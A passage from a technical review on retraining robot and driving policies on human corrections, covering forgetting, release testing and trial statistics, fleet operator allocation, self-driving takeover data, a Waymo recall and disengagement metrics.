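It also doesn't prevent every regression on the task itself. After RECAP's first round, box-assembly throughput fell even though the success rate rose, so the average attempt must have become slower. For example, a policy that succeeds in 70% of 300-second attempts would make 8.4 boxes an hour, while one that succeeds in 80% of 400-second attempts would make 7.2. The second round doubled throughput. A team that tested only success would have missed the first-round drop, but testing only throughput might have led it to stop before the second round.

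A cheaper option is to average the old and new weights. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, use

θ = (1 − m) · θ_old + m · θ_new

With m = 0.25, a weight that training moved from 2.0 to 3.0 ends up at 2.25. The merged policies kept more of their general skills. On real robots, their success rate at the new task in unfamiliar settings was about 40% higher on average than with the best earlier fine-tuning method. Merging needs no extra training, but engineers have to test several values of m. Yadav and colleagues used new demonstrations, so it is less clear how well merging preserves a small correction.

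All these methods limit how far the policy moves from its earlier behaviour. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the size of this change predicted forgetting well in language models and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh attempts changed it less than supervised fine-tuning did, and caused less forgetting. RECAP may not share this advantage because it trains the policy to imitate recorded actions. Before testing on a robot, engineers can run the old and new policies on stored observations from old tasks and look for large differences in their actions.

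### Freezing the model

FlowDAgger adapts a frozen VLA by training a small network to choose its input noise. To test how well this preserves old skills, Murray and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a simulated hammering task, then tested it on five other tasks it already did well.

| Method | Hammering | Average of five other tasks | Pushing, the worst of the five for FlowDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 96% | 96% |
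| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% | 56% |
| Residual policy | 56% | 69% | 8% |
| LoRA | 68% | 30% | 36% |
| Full fine-tuning on demonstrations | 80% | 2% | 0% |

On average, FlowDAgger lost far less than the other methods, but its performance at pushing still fell by 40 points. The residual policy's results also show that freezing the base model doesn't guarantee that the robot keeps its old skills, because the robot acts on the combined output of the base model and the small network, and the small network can change that output on any task.

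Tharwat and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a noise-choosing network on a sequence of tasks with reinforcement learning. Success on the frozen model's earlier tasks fell by 30.8 points. To reduce this loss, they used a world model to predict what the robot would see during an old task, starting from a stored first image. During training, they penalised the network for changing its behaviour in these predicted situations. With this penalty, success on the earlier tasks ended 1.6 points above its original level.

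The world model was too inaccurate to train the robot on new tasks, but accurate enough for this rehearsal. Rehearsing this way avoids storing old recordings, though it takes extra computation at every update.

If the robot knows which task it is doing, a simpler safeguard is to switch off the small network during every task except the one it was trained to correct. The frozen model then behaves exactly as before on those other tasks. The robot can still lose skills in other situations within the corrected task.

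Forgetting can also affect the small network itself. Frequent updates caused trouble for CR-DAgger's residual policy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting as the training data kept changing. A common remedy is to retrain the network on all the corrections at the end.

### FlowCorrect's local edits

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to change the policy only near the situations the operator corrected. The operator holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and nudges the robot while the policy keeps running. Training fits about 10,000 added weights that steer the frozen policy towards the corrected movement. A second small network then learns to recognise when a correction is needed, and switches the added weights on or off.

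The researchers tested four tasks on a real arm: picking and placing a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part. Each base policy had learned from eight demonstrations. For each task, the researchers corrected three starting positions where the policy did badly, plus one case outside the demonstrations. They collected ten corrected attempts per case and added five successful attempts without corrections. They then tested on the corrected cases and on a grid of 30 ordinary positions.

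| Policy | Corrected cases | 30 ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 50% |
| FlowCorrect | 84% | 65% |
| FlowCorrect without the on/off network | 71% | 54% |
| Whole policy retrained | 92% | 58% |
| Whole policy retrained without the successful attempts | 90% | 37% |

Retraining the whole policy worked better on the corrected cases, while FlowCorrect did better on the ordinary positions. FlowCorrect also used less graphics memory (4.4 gigabytes, compared with 19.2) and less time (30 minutes, compared with 53). The last row shows how much damage training on corrections alone can do, and how much five successful attempts can help.

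The average over the 30 positions can rise even if some positions that used to work now fail. It may also include three of the corrected cases, which lie within the same grid. If it does, success on the other 27 positions rose from about 55% to 63% with FlowCorrect but fell slightly, to 54%, with full retraining.

Local edits can conflict too. In one pick-and-place case, FlowCorrect succeeded only 3 times in 10 because a nearby case needed a correction in a different direction. With a smaller cup, it succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials, while full retraining succeeded every time.

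### A release test

Engineers should write down the test and its pass marks before they see the new policy's results, and keep the test cases out of training.

| Step | What to run | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed old cases | Every task and important situation the earlier policy handled, from recorded starting positions | Any skill collapses, or overall success falls by more than the agreed limit |
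| New failure cases | Fresh examples of the failures that the corrections were meant to fix | No clear improvement |
| Unassisted trials | Ordinary starts, with no help except an emergency stop | Success, speed or safety is worse than agreed |
| Staged rollout | One robot, then a few, with an operator watching | Interventions, failures or damage pass a set limit |
| Rollback | A practice switch back to the old policy | The old policy doesn't work as before |

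Tests on the old cases should report results for each task separately, because FlowDAgger's average would have hidden that it got worse at pushing. The cases should also include different instructions for the same scene, to check that the policy still follows instructions.

During the staged rollout, engineers should randomly choose which robots keep the old policy. Otherwise, an easier batch of boxes could make the new policy look better. Operators should use the same intervention rules for both.

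For a rollback to work, engineers have to save the old weights along with the matching action scale, any residual policy and the thresholds at which the robot asks for help. An old policy running with the new action scale could fail even though its weights are unchanged.

### How many trials to run

Suppose the old policy succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and the new one in 42 of 50. A standard two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.37, so two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true change in success rate runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a gain of 7. The result is therefore consistent with both no regression and a serious one.

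To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For a fall from 90% to 85%, this is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 trials per policy. At five minutes per trial, testing both policies would take about 113 robot-hours. With 50 trials each, the same test could reliably detect only a fall from 90% to about 68%.

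A collapse in a skill is much easier to detect than a small decline. Engineers could run five trials on each old task and investigate any task with fewer than three successes. This would catch 94% of skills that had fallen to 20% success and flag fewer than 1% of those still at 90%. With 20 tasks all still at 90%, there would be about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm, so it makes sense to repeat the trials on a flagged task before rejecting the policy.

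Paired trials can reduce the number of trials needed to detect smaller changes in success rate. Engineers run both policies from the same starting positions and compare the cases where only one succeeds. Suppose only the old policy succeeds in 7% of pairs and only the new one in 2%. The new policy's success rate is then 5 points lower, and about 280 pairs are enough to detect the drop. If the starting position has little effect on the outcome, pairing saves almost no trials.

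In *Body and Soul*, the assisted and unassisted systems had different outcomes in 48 of 200 shared scenes, or 24%. If the scene had made no difference, one would expect their outcomes to differ in about 47%. Testing both systems on the same scenes roughly halved the number of trials needed there, although this pairing may help less when retraining has changed the policy a lot. It also takes work to put the objects back in the same places. Engineers should vary which policy goes first.

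Simulation makes it practical to run 680 trials per policy and to repeat each starting position exactly. It is most useful for finding large losses and choosing which cases to repeat on the real robot. But a simulator may model cardboard or contact forces inaccurately, and Zhu, Hong and colleagues' results suggest that simulated tests can underestimate forgetting. Engineers can reject a policy that clearly loses old skills in a trusted simulation, but a policy that passes still needs trials on the real robot.

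## Running the loop across a fleet of robots

Robots that share a policy can learn from each other's mistakes. If an operator shows one robot how to separate two stuck cardboard sheets, every robot may be able to do it after the next policy update. But sharing a policy saves little labour if each robot still needs its own operator. When there are fewer operators than robots, some robots have to wait for help.

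### Who gets help first

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats supervising a fleet as a problem of allocating operators to robots. At every time step, a program fills in an N × M grid α, with a row for each robot and a column for each operator. It sets αᵢⱼ to 1 if operator j should help robot i, and to 0 otherwise. No row or column may contain more than one 1, so an operator helps only one robot at a time and no robot gets two operators.

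The program gives each robot a priority score and sends free operators to the robots with the highest scores. Once an operator starts helping a robot, they stay with it for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

The rule that Hoque and colleagues propose, C.U.R., ranks robots in this order:

1. robots that cannot continue until a person resets them,
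2. robots whose policy is uncertain, as measured by disagreement across an ensemble,
3. robots that a value function predicts will soon need a reset.

Suppose two operators are free and four robots are running. Robot A has pushed its object out of reach, B is uncertain, C is likely to drop something, and D is fine. The operators go to A and B, and C waits. Early in training, however, C.U.R. leaves A idle and sends the operators to B and C, because a bad policy would soon need another reset if A were reset now, while a takeover produces training data.

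Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 trained networks acting as the operators. During training, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rules in all three environments. They then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with resets but no takeovers, and counted completed tasks.

| Rule used during training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube in a hand |
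|---|---|---|---|
| No takeovers | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random choice of robot | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Most uncertain first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

With about the same operator time, random allocation did nearly as well as C.U.R. on two-legged walking and better on the cube task. Sending help to the robots that need it most doesn't always produce the best training data.

C.U.R. led by only a small margin when two people helped over the internet as four real arms pushed cubes. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the policy could be uncertain even when it didn't need help. The model also assumes that operators are equally skilled and can switch robots instantly, which makes every rule look better than it would in practice.

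### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues compare allocation rules by their return on human effort:

(M / N) · (total reward) / (1 + total helping time)

In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and help time is the total across all operators, in hundreds of steps. Suppose two operators look after four robots. Under one rule, the robots complete 60 tasks with 400 steps of help, for a return of (2/4) · 60 / (1 + 4) = 6. Under another, they complete 66 tasks with 1,000 steps of help, for a return of (2/4) · 66 / (1 + 10) = 3. The second rule completes more tasks, but its return is lower because it uses much more human time per task.

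The measure is less useful for comparing fleets of different sizes. If eight robots completed 120 tasks with the same two operators and the same 400 steps of help, the return would still be 6, although each operator's work would have produced twice as much. If the company instead added two idle operators to the original fleet, the return would double to 12. The version that Li and colleagues used to test Reward-DAgger has no M/N factor, but it counts the episodes with an intervention, regardless of how long the help lasted.

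### One operator, several robots

An operator can leave a robot unwatched only if something else detects when it gets stuck. In Genie Centurion, the rewinding system by Wang and colleagues, Task Sentinel does this. This small vision-language model with an added classifier takes the current camera image and the instruction, and outputs 1 if the current step is complete and 0 if it isn't. If the output is 1, the robot moves to the next step. If it is still 0 when a time limit runs out, the robot stops and waits for an operator.

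To train the completion detector, people mark where each step of a task begins and ends. Frames from the last second of a successful step are labeled complete, and all others incomplete. Wang and colleagues chose to detect completion because the kinds of failure change as the policy improves, while a finished step looks the same. The drawback is that failures are reported late. If a step has a 20-second limit and the robot drops the ham after two seconds, nobody is alerted for another 18 seconds.

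An operator watches a single robot in early rounds, when the policy fails often, and takes on more robots as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues note that two earlier fleet systems, Fleet-DAgger and Sirius-Fleet, also predict which robots need supervision and schedule it, but had not been tested on complex real-world tasks, such as those that require two arms, many steps or high precision.

A standard queueing formula shows how much depends on the policy. The figures below assume that calls arrive at random and take two minutes on average to handle.

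| Robots per operator | Average running time before a call | Operator busy | Share of robot time spent running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 minutes | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 8 minutes | 69% | 69% |
| 8 | 8 minutes | 97% | 48% |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 76% | 76% |

Going from four robots to eight with the same policy adds only about one running robot on average, because the others are waiting for human help. Halving the rate at which robots call for help adds more than two.

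### SOP: a policy that changes during the shift

In most of the methods so far, a round ends before retraining begins. *SOP* (January 2026), from AgiBot, removes that break. Ten two-armed robots share one policy. Four restock groceries, three fold laundry and three assemble boxes, and the loop runs continuously:

1. Each robot runs the latest policy it has, and an operator can take over.
2. When an episode ends, the robot uploads the recording.
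3. A program on cloud computers, the learner, trains on new recordings from every robot mixed with older demonstrations.
4. After every 25 training steps, the learner publishes the weights that have changed, about 780 megabytes.
5. The robots usually receive them within seconds to tens of seconds, and switch to the new policy between episodes.

Waiting until an episode ends means that no recording mixes the actions of two policies.

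After three hours with HG-DAgger as the training method, success rates were 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 across the three groups of tasks. There were 200 test trials for restocking and 50 each for folding and box assembly. Success was lower with RECAP, the reinforcement learning method from Physical Intelligence, and the gap was largest in restocking, which involves hundreds of different objects. The SOP paper suggests that a value function covering so many objects is hard to learn. That function was also trained beforehand and not updated during the run, which may have held RECAP back.

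*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, doesn't support a general ranking of HG-DAgger and RECAP. It used 16 AgiBot robots on eight tasks and gave each online method four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. HG-DAgger and RECAP both averaged 0.85, but RECAP did better at brewing tea (0.84 against 0.60) and HG-DAgger at packing shoes (0.90 against 0.70). A third method, which averaged 0.95, uses reinforcement learning and updates its value function as new data arrives. It evaluates operators' actions as experience rather than assuming they are correct. The scores for the four longest tasks, including tea and shoes, give partial credit, so they are not directly comparable with SOP's success rates.

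### Is the speed-up linear?

SOP also reports training on restocking alone with one, two and four robots, and describes the improvement in speed as near-linear. Multiplying each run's time by its number of robots gives the robot-hours.

| Robots | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-hours to reach 80% | Success after 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 4.2 | 88.7% |
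| 4 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 92.5% |

With a linear speed-up, four robots would have needed 43 minutes. They took 72, so they were 2.4 times as fast as one robot and used 65% more robot time. "Near-linear" overstates that speed-up. Most of the extra robot time came from going from one robot to two, and going from two to four added only 13%. But the single robot barely reached 80% success before the run ended, so a little noise in its measured success rate could have changed its measured time a lot. Three fleet sizes are also too few to predict how 50 robots would perform.

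Four robots may still be worth the extra robot time, because they finished sooner and their policy was 12 points better after three hours. It is unclear whether they saved human time, because *SOP* doesn't report how many operators were on duty.

The same caution applies to *SOP*'s comparison with demonstrations. For a policy trained on half the original data, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online training raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The setup implies four robots, or 12 robot-hours, so the online run used about a seventh of the robot time, not the twenty-seventh suggested by comparing 3 hours with 80. The 80 hours were probably the other half of a dataset covering all three groups of tasks, in which case only about 50 of them showed restocking. Online training still improved success far more, by 23 points against 4.

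### How much does a 96-robot fleet still need corrections?

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, proposes Collective Experience Learning, in which a fleet improves by learning from its own successes. Operators give no new corrections at this stage, but the policy has already learned from many earlier ones. Across five tasks, average success was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections with HG-DAgger, and 97.3% after the fleet trained on its own attempts. Corrections accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total improvement over demonstrations.

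For the hardest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the correction data included 978 successful episodes, and operators controlled the robot for 58% of the frames. At two and a half minutes an episode, that is about 24 hours of human control. Starting without human corrections would have been difficult, because the policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 120 trials, so it would have had very few successes to learn from.

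The method for the last stage, FERT, trains only on actions from successful attempts and uses failures to decide which of those actions to practise. When an attempt fails, it takes roughly the last three seconds and searches the successful recordings for the ten that contain the most similar stretch. It adds a second on either side of each stretch and raises the sampling weight w of the action chunks inside:

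w ← 0.88w + (share of the chunk inside a retrieved stretch)

A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. Its weight rises to 1.44 if it lies entirely inside one retrieved stretch and falls to 0.44 if it wasn't retrieved. Training then draws the retrieved chunk about three times as often. If robots repeatedly fail to close the lid, they will therefore be trained more on recordings of lids closing properly.

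With 16 robots, the policy succeeded at phone packing in 86.7% of trials when retrieval selected which successes to copy, and in 64.2% without retrieval. The policy began this stage at 79.2%, so copying successes indiscriminately made it worse.

Fleet size mattered too. Collection time per robot was the same within each column below, so larger fleets had more data.

| Robots | After corrections, starting from 1.7% | After FERT, starting from 79.2% |
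|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | – |
| 4 | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| 32 | – | 92.5% |
| 64 | – | 95.0% |
| 96 | – | 98.3% |

The policy that reached 79.2% learned from the combined corrections of all four fleet sizes. Every test used two robots that had supplied no training data, which probably explains why corrections from a single robot were so unhelpful. On stool assembly, those corrections cut success from 63.3% to 1.7%. The researchers suspect that the policy had fitted itself to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, which is a good reason to pool data from different surroundings and operators.

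Adding robots to the correction fleet also didn't reliably improve results. Doubling it from 8 to 16 robots added only 2.5 points on phone packing and lowered stool assembly from 80.0% to 63.3%. Operators may have been spread too thinly, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The largest correction fleet had 16 robots, so the experiment also doesn't show what 96 could have achieved with continued corrections.

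### The work that remains

During the last stage, people still reset every scene, labelled every attempt as a success or a failure and watched for danger. The 96-robot run produced 9,834 episodes in just under seven working hours. If resetting and labelling each episode took one person 30 seconds, the run would have needed about 82 hours of work, or about 12 people working without a pause. The paper doesn't give the actual number of people.

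On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment. Most of the idle time was probably spent waiting for people to reset scenes. One or more robots broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time.

Letting each robot work at its own pace helped the fleet collect more episodes. The researchers replayed the day's timings as if every policy update had to wait for one episode from each robot, and found that the fleet would have collected only a third as many.

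### How often to send out a new policy

SOP publishes new weights every 25 training steps so that operators correct the current policy's mistakes rather than an older version's. But more frequent updates are not always better. FERT varied the interval with 16 robots, and success at phone packing was 75.0% with an update every 100 steps, 86.7% with one every 500 and 80.0% with one every 1,500. FERT suggests that very short intervals leave too little experience from each version. The difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be due to chance, and a step in one system isn't equivalent to a step in another.

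Updates within seconds also leave no time for the release test described earlier. A bad update could reach every robot before anyone notices, and operators could then face the same new mistake across the whole fleet at once. That may be acceptable in a supervised training session with T-shirts and boxes, but robots in ordinary service should probably run only versions that have passed the test.

### Evidence from companies

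Remote help is common in industry. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues listed Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox among the companies that use remote operators to assist their fleets. But this doesn't mean that these companies retrain their robots on the operators' actions, or that the robots need less help over time.

AgiBot, whose researchers worked on Genie Centurion, SOP, *Learning while Deploying* and the 96-robot study, has published the most detailed measurements of fleet retraining discussed here. The researchers describe their methods and report how many trials they ran, but in each case the team that built the system also ran the comparison. Physical Intelligence has also published measurements for RECAP.

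Two claims in *SOP* are harder to assess. It reports that its robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse, but gives no success or intervention counts for those runs. It also reports that throughput roughly doubled, but that figure excludes the time people spent resetting the scene.

To show that operator time is falling in real service, a company would need to report, month by month:

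- **All paid operator hours per robot-hour**, including watching, waiting for calls, resetting and labelling.
- **Successful tasks per robot-hour**, so that slower robots don't look like more independent ones.
- **Calls for help per robot-hour and how long robots wait**, including calls that nobody answered.
- **Unassisted success** on a random sample of attempts.
- **The mix of sites and tasks**, with new ones reported separately.

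Operator time per robot-hour and the number of tasks each robot completes per hour should be considered together. Suppose a company starts with 10 operators for 20 robots, and each robot completes 30 tasks an hour. Six months later, it has 8 operators for 40 robots, and each robot completes 10 tasks an hour. Operator time has fallen from 30 to 12 minutes per robot-hour, but has risen from 1.0 to 1.2 minutes per task.

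## Retraining self-driving cars on human takeovers

Car companies can collect corrections from customers who use driver assistance. These customers act as operators, watching the road and taking over when necessary. A large fleet can produce far more takeovers than a robotics laboratory, but its drivers have no shared protocol for when to intervene.

### From a takeover to a software update

Companies call the loop that turns fleet recordings into better policies a data engine or data flywheel. They publish only parts of it, but their accounts fit together roughly as follows:

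1. **Trigger.** A driver takes over, or a program in the car detects an unusual situation.
2. **Upload.** The car sends a recording. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, describe production cars in China that save the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, including the sensor data, the policy's plans and the driver's response.
3. **Search.** Engineers look for recordings of similar situations, so that they don't train on a single example.
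4. **Labelling or simulation.** People or programs decide what the car should have done, or rebuild the scene so that a policy can practise in it.
5. **Retraining.** The policy trains on the new examples along with older data.
6. **Background testing.** The new policy drives in simulation, or runs in shadow mode, where it computes its actions in a real car without controlling it.
7. **Staged release.** The company updates a few cars first, then the rest.

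In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, described how the company finds useful recordings. The cars can run small networks that recognise particular situations. The cars can also compare what the driving policy predicted with what happened, a comparison that Tesla's older talks called shadow mode. If a person steers around a puddle that the policy would have driven through, the car can save the recording even though nobody took over. The rare events Elluswamy showed came from people driving manually, so takeovers are only one source of Tesla's training data.

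A disagreement in shadow mode may only mean that the person prefers another lane. Agreement is also weak evidence that the policy can drive, because the person's steering keeps the car in familiar situations. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, compared a policy trained only on recordings of human driving with two trained in simulators. The policy trained on recordings was the best at predicting human driving it hadn't seen, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But it passed only 5 of 24 tests of steering a simulated car back to a good position in its lane, while the other two passed all 24.

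Elluswamy also considers evaluation the hardest part of the work, partly because good predictions on recordings may not lead to good driving. Tesla therefore reruns old failures in a learned simulator with newer policies. In one example, the old policy passed too close to a pedestrian and the newer one moved over much earlier. The talk gives no success rate for these reruns.

### Learning without takeovers

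Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no driver can take over. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic that flags poor driving in recordings of its drives. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it after a safety review. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that feedback from riders and local communities helps find problems.

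The Critic, the simulator and the driving policy all derive from the same large model. If that model represents a situation incorrectly, the policy may handle it badly, the simulator may get it wrong and the Critic may not flag the bad driving. However, a separate program in Waymo's cars checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Waymo also argues that supervised miles cannot replace driverless ones, because people may unconsciously help the car through unfamiliar situations. This fits the earlier point that a policy never encounters the failures its operator prevents. But Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, since some of its competitors rely on supervised driving.

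Wayve, a British company, tests with a safety operator. In *AI that drives change*, Welsch (2026) describes riding through London while the operator sat with both hands on his thighs. *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that Wayve's policy approached its UK performance on American roads after 500 hours of extra US data. That suggests the policy adapts quickly to new places, but it doesn't show how much takeovers contributed.

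comma.ai goes furthest in replacing human corrections. Its simulator lets the policy drift off course, and a model that has seen where the human driver ended up computes how to get back there. This in effect automates DAgger's labelling step. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a simulator trained on 2.5 million minutes of video, without labels or hand-picked rare cases. The method clearly teaches lane keeping, but Goff and colleagues evaluated only steering, so their results say little about sudden hazards.

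### Three kinds of human help

Companies and journalists often count different kinds of human help together, although they provide different training data.

| Event | What the human does | Why it is a noisy label |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's takeover | Drives their own car | The customer may be impatient, cautious or simply want another lane |
| Safety driver's disengagement | Takes control of a test car as part of the job | Company rules may require an early takeover, and the company chooses the routes |
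| Remote assistance | Advises the car, which keeps driving itself | It shows that the car was unsure, but provides no steering to copy |

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car, so for training, these actions are a takeover. A remote assistant gives advice, which is closer to an instruction. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analysis of federal crash reports, found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote operator driving at the time of the crash.

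Many takeovers have little to do with immediate danger. In Ren and colleagues' recordings, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation (such as missing a turn), 33.5% involved lane changes and 22.3% involved avoiding obstacles. A missed turn is a mistake, but a policy that learned to treat it as seriously as a near-collision might make a risky lane change to avoid missing the next turn.

*DRARL* (2025) tries to identify the reason for each takeover before training on it and discards "casual" ones that the policy did not cause. To test this filter, the researchers used 2,400 frames of normal driving as stand-ins for casual takeovers. Real casual takeovers are probably harder to recognise, because a cautious driver tends to step in when something looks slightly wrong.

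### Training on simulated takeovers

In a simulator, a program can act as the operator, which avoids these problems. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave its program the exact position of everything on the road. The program took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than 0.2. Each round produced about 5,800 to 8,600 samples.

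The policy first cloned the program's actions, mixed with the original demonstrations. It then went through preference training, which compares the program's action y⁺ with the policy's own most likely action y⁻:

L = −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺) − β ln π(y⁻) − γ) + ln σ(−γ), with β = γ = 0.1

If the policy gives y⁺ a probability of 0.1 and y⁻ a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.088. The loss is zero once the policy gives the program's action the highest probability, so such cases do not contribute to training.

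| Training | Success on 220 simulated routes |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| One round, cloning only | 29.8% |
| One round, preferences only | 33.2% |
| One round, both | 34.9% |
| Four rounds, both | 40.8% |

A fifth round brought no clear gain. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which detects traffic lights but doesn't recognise whether they are red or green. The supervising program succeeded on 83.5% of routes, so there was still a lot to learn from it. The results are also weak evidence about learning from real drivers, since the program was never impatient or distracted.

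*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains a driving VLA on similar simulated takeovers and on the moments before each one. The frames from those earlier moments come with written descriptions but no driving actions, so the model can learn to recognise approaching danger without copying the driving that led to it.

### Training on real takeovers

Ren and colleagues used 11,162 real takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often react late, so the team made copies of each correction that start half a second earlier, one second earlier and so on. If the driver swerves three seconds from now, a one-second shift moves the swerve to two seconds from now. Some shifted paths leave the road, so the candidate paths also include the policy's own 32 plans and random variations of them.

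A scoring network then ranks the candidates. In normal driving, it learns to prefer the one closest to what the car actually did. For the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson counts only a tenth as much, and training adds the loss

ln(1 + e^(s_rec − s_alt))

where s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is a kind of average score for the alternatives. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores one point above the alternatives and 0.31 if it scores one point below, so training pushes its score down.

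When Ren and colleagues retrain the driving policy, they replace the recorded path only in those six seconds, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. They also freeze everything except the part of the policy that plans and chooses paths.

In simulated scenes rebuilt from real recordings, the deployed policy succeeded 70.87% of the time. Cloning the recorded driving raised this to 75.30%, and the new method raised it to 81.60%, with 37% fewer failures than before retraining. This is good evidence that late corrections are worth repairing before a policy copies them, although it comes only from simulation. The scoring network also treats the seconds before every takeover as suspect, even when the driver had no good reason to intervene. The policy's original plan is still one of the candidates and can be selected, which should limit the harm from unnecessary takeovers.

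*World Engine* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) instead looks for failures in driving logs, rebuilds the scenes, creates harder variations and trains on them with reinforcement learning. In a simulator for production cars, this cut collisions by up to 45.5%. The researchers also report about 200 km of driving in Shanghai without a disengagement. This road test is very weak evidence, because if disengagements happen at random, a car that needs one every 67 km on average would have a 5% chance of finishing 200 km without any.

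### A software update that made cars worse

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a regression in unusual detail. Waymo's cars already had a rule against blocking buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. The new predictions could trigger the rule wrongly while a car was waiting for a stopped school bus, so that the car drove on as if it were in the bus's way, even though the bus's red lights were still flashing.

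Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these incidents. Waymo sent out a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it 56 days after the first known incident. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

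According to Michigan Public (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so that count alone doesn't show whether the fix failed.

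The problem evidently went unnoticed in the several weeks before the wide release, perhaps because encounters with stopped school buses are a small part of driving. A release test therefore needs to include cases like these even when an update seems unrelated to buses.

### Disengagement reports and crash data

California has long been the main public source of disengagement figures. Since 2014, its rules have required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The department says the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

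Companies also don't have to report tests in other states, simulations, driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, or cars operating under a deployment permit. As a company moves its best cars from testing into commercial service, those cars drop out of the figures, so its reported disengagement rate could get worse even as its fleet improves.

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new safety measures. The February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on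 roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

Hard braking is more consistent than a disengagement because it doesn't depend on how nervous the safety driver is. But it isn't always a mistake, since a car should brake hard if a child runs into the road.

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety, but they are rare, and their number also depends on where and how far the cars drive. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports the company's own comparison with average human drivers over more than 170 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes in each of three categories: crashes that caused injury, caused serious injury or death, or set off an airbag. That is a strong result for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much retraining contributed.

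*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. A monthly count can rise simply because people drive more miles with the systems, but Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage.

### Why miles per takeover can mislead

Suppose a policy needs a takeover every 10 miles in cities and every 100 miles on highways. The table shows the same cars over three months, with no change to the policy.

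| Month | City miles | Highway miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 500 | 500 | 50 + 5 = 55 | 18 |
| April, more highway driving | 200 | 800 | 20 + 8 = 28 | 36 |
| May, drivers skip a quarter of their usual takeovers | 200 | 800 | 15 + 6 = 21 | 48 |

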